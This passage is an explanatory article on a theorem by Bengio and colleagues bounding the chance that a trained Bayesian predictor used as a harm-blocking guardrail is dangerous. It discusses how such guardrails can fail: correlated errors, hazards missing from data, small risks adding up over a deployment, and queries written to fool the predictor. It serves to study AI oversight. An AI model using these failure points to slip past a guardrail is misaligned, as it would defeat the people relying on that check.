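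Their predictor learns from data that separate claims from facts. If an engineer writes that a bridge is safe, the data record that the engineer wrote it, and the predictor estimates the bridge's safety as a separate unknown. The training target is the posterior, the set of probabilities that follows by Bayes' rule from a fixed body of data and some starting assumptions. Training never rewards the predictor for what happens after people use its answers. A guardrail then uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the odds of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

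A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of the harm by more than a set factor, compared with withholding every answer. Sort all possible predictors into groups by their training loss, which measures how far they are from the posterior. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C the most that training can multiply the share in any group. Then

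probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

After training, the share of dangerous predictors in every group is at most C × R. The overall probability is an average of those shares, so it is also at most C × R. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion.

So the result is only as strong as the argument that R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, which might require the guardrail to misjudge 100 messages to each user. If each of those 10,000 errors independently had a 1% chance of occurring, the chance of them all occurring would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

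They call this figure illustrative and note that the theorem doesn't assume independence. A network's errors are often related, just as two car sensors can both miss the same strange scene. A predictor that wrongly treats emotional dependence on a chatbot as harmless might misjudge most of the 10,000 messages, and the probability of that single error could be far higher than 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

The argument for a small C is that training does not reward predictors for real-world consequences, so it does not directly favour dangerous ones. Nobody can compute C or R directly in practice. Testers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses, but finding none would not prove the claim.

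The theorem also measures harm by the posterior's probabilities, not by what would actually happen. If the data contain no hint of some hazard, a perfectly trained predictor will miss it and still qualify as safe under the theorem. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorems don't settle whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards. The theorems address whether a learned world model is honest, not whether it is adequate.

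They also have to assume that the guardrail works over a whole deployment, because small risks can add up. Suppose each answer raises the logarithm of the odds of harm by 0.01. If these increases add up, 1,000 answers multiply the odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which turns a risk of one in a million into about 2%. The guarantee doesn't cover deliberate misuse, queries written to fool the predictor, AI agents that developers build on it, or interactions between several predictors. People must also decide which harm the guardrail should prevent.

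Developers could score such a predictor's everyday forecasts against outcomes, as meteorologists do. But the guardrail would rely on its estimates for disasters that have never happened, and developers would have no record to compare those estimates with.
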